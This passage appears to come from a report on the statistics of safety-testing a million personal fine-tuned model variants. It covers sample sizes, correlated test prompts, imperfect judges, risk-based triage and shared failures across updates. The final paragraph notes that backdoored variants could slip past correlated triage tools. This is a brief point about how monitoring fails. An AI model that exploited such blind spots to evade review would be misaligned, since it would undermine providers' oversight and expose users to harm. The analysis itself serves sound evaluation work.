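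Rodriguez and colleagues paid about a quarter of a cent per prompt for software to write the prompts and judge the answers. At that rate, 30 billion prompts would cost about $75 million, plus the computing needed to generate the answers. Small tests cost much less but often miss rare failures. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure, and a model that fails on one in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

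A failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict. If each of the million users sent 30 prompts a day, that rate would still mean an expected 3,000 harmful answers a day. This estimate multiplies the number of prompts by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for services in operation.

The 95% confidence level applies to each variant's test separately, so 30 billion clean answers would not clear the whole catalogue at once. If 10,000 variants each failed once in 10,000 prompts, about 500 of them would still pass. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in monitoring large collections of components, most of which have never failed. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by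 the million tests. Each variant then needs about 168,000 clean answers, for a total of about 168 billion.

The provider could save money by sending a single prompt to each of many variants, but that answers a different question.

| Test with no failures | Answers needed | What it shows with 95% confidence | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 random prompts to one variant | 30,000 | This variant fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts | Any other variant could be unsafe |
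| One random prompt to each of 30,000 random variants | 30,000 | The average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 100 variants could fail on every prompt |
| 30,000 random prompts to each of 3,000 random variants | 90 million | Roughly, fewer than 0.1% of variants fail that often | Up to about 1,000 unsafe variants, none of them identified |
| 30,000 random prompts to every variant | 30 billion | Each variant, taken separately, is below the limit | Some variants above the limit passed by luck |

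### Random samples and perfect judges

These limits assume that the provider samples at random and judges every answer correctly. A provider that holds all the variants can easily sample them at random, as long as it doesn't restrict the sample to users who volunteer. Sampling prompts at random is harder, because they should represent what each variant's user will ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. This is expected, since the tests are meant to imitate attackers, but it means that finding no failures on them doesn't limit the failure rate in ordinary use without some further assumption.

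Test writers also tend to produce many versions of the same prompt. A variant that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each adds less than a full trial. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 30,000 prompts is then worth about 8,800 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of only about 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

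Imperfect judging weakens the result further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly it looked for them. If reviewers recognise only half of the unsafe variants, a clean sample of 3,000 limits the unsafe share to 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000 would also flag about 30 of the 30,000 answers from a perfectly safe variant. Across the catalogue, somebody would have to check about 30 million false alarms.

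The provider must also decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and all of those plus gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but had a non-refusal rate of 14.1%. A variant's measured safety can therefore depend on which definition the provider uses, even if its answers stay the same.

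Targeted tests can provide more evidence than random prompts. Suppose a series of attacks gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe variants and 10% of safe ones. A safe variant is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the attacks. Kaur calculates that equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 random prompts if unsafe models failed once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often. The 90% and 10% are invented, so a provider would have to measure its own rates on variants known to be unsafe or safe. It should also count a whole series as one trial if each attack depends on the answer to the previous one.

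### Why popularity stops helping

Social platforms can save much of this effort by reviewing popular posts first. If 1% of a million posts receive 80% of the views, a platform can cover that 80% by reviewing 10,000 posts, which takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

That degree of concentration is realistic. Sensor Tower found that the top 1% of app publishers received 80% of downloads in the third quarter of 2019. More recently, theCUBE Research reported an even more lopsided split on Hugging Face, where 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found less extreme concentration there, with 2,875 of about 851,000 models receiving 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models, probably by mistake, since the study combined the top 200 from each of 265 weeks. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and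 colleagues, 2026) found that a YouTube video needs only 1,000 views to reach the top 10%.

Concentration also reduces the effect of a surge in new items. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports that the store gained almost 560,000 apps in the first half of 2026, but downloads rose only 2%. Most of the new apps presumably have few users, so reviewing them late exposes few people to harm.

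A personal variant has one user. If all users are equally active, reviewing 1% of the variants covers 1% of use, and covering 80% takes 200,000 hours instead of 2,500. In practice, some users are more active than others. If the busiest 1% sent 10% of all prompts, reviewing their variants first would cover 10% of use, but it would subject the heaviest users to the most scrutiny without any sign that their variants were worse. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of harm, since someone who rarely uses a variant might use it to write one fraudulent message and send it to thousands of people.

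### Sampling by risk

A provider can instead focus its review on the variants it expects to be riskiest. It might sort variants by the kind of data they were trained on, by a weight-screening score or by how much a short test shows their refusals have weakened. Suppose this produces a high-risk group of 100,000 variants, 4,000 of them unsafe, and a low-risk group of 900,000 that contains the other 1,000 unsafe variants.

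A provider with time for 10,000 reviews would find about 50 unsafe variants if it chose at random. If it instead reviewed 7,000 from the high-risk group and 3,000 from the low-risk group, it would find about 283. Only about three would come from the low-risk group, but without those 3,000 reviews the provider could not tell whether the group was actually low-risk.

To estimate the unsafe share of the whole catalogue, the provider has to weight each group by its size, as Meta does when it samples views. Without weights, the provider would estimate 2.8% from this sample instead of 0.5%.

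Measuring how many unsafe variants triage misses is slow. In the main example, one in about 1,950 of the passed variants is unsafe. A provider that reviewed a random 2% of them, or about 19,500, would spend almost 4,900 hours and find about ten. From those ten, it could estimate only that triage had missed between 240 and 920 unsafe variants, a recall of 83% to 95%. Reviewing the sample would take 80% as long as reviewing every flagged variant.

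Risk scores also direct reviewers towards people with unusual data, such as nurses and security testers. A provider could reduce the intrusion on their privacy by running further automated tests on those variants before a human reviewer sees them.

### When variants fail together

The same training process makes all the variants, so their failures may have a common cause. Two hypothetical providers each retrain a million variants every month. At the first, each variant independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, and the number of unsafe variants each month is nearly always between 4,860 and 5,140. At the second, one monthly update in 200 makes every variant unsafe, and the rest make none unsafe. Both average 5,000 unsafe variants a month, but they need different kinds of review.

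The first provider can plan for 38 reviewers. At the second, the same number of reviewers would see only false alarms for years and then face 900,000 correct flags in one month. They would not need to review every flag, though, because checking any few variants would expose the fault and one correction could repair them all. The second provider would do better to test each update on a few variants before giving it to everyone.

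A random sample of the current catalogue is still valid when variants fail for shared causes. If 3,000 randomly chosen variants are safe, the 0.1% limit holds for this month's million, but the sample can't show whether next month's update will be safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 updates has a serious fault, the provider would need about 300 consecutive updates without one, which would take 25 years at one a month.

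The sample also has to come from the whole catalogue. Suppose the provider trains variants in batches and, for convenience, takes 100 from each of 30 batches. If the correlation within a batch is 0.1, the correction for similar prompts applies here too, and it divides the sample size by 10.9. The 3,000 variants provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, so finding no unsafe variants puts an upper bound of about 1.1% on the unsafe share.

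Many shared faults would probably affect only some variants. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, for example, training on general instruction data weakened refusals. If 12 of the 15 unsafe variants in a random sample had been trained on programming projects, the provider could test every other variant trained on similar data, and perhaps change how it trains on such data.

Triage tools can also share faults. Suppose the provider adds a second tool that also catches 90% of unsafe variants and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and reviewers examine anything that either tool flags. If the tools make independent errors, the number of missed variants falls from 500 to 50, and reviewers spend about 5,000 more hours. Catching the same 450 with the looser threshold would take four times as many extra hours. But if both tools miss the same kind of variant, such as those with hidden backdoors, reviewers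 spend nearly as many extra hours and still miss all 500.
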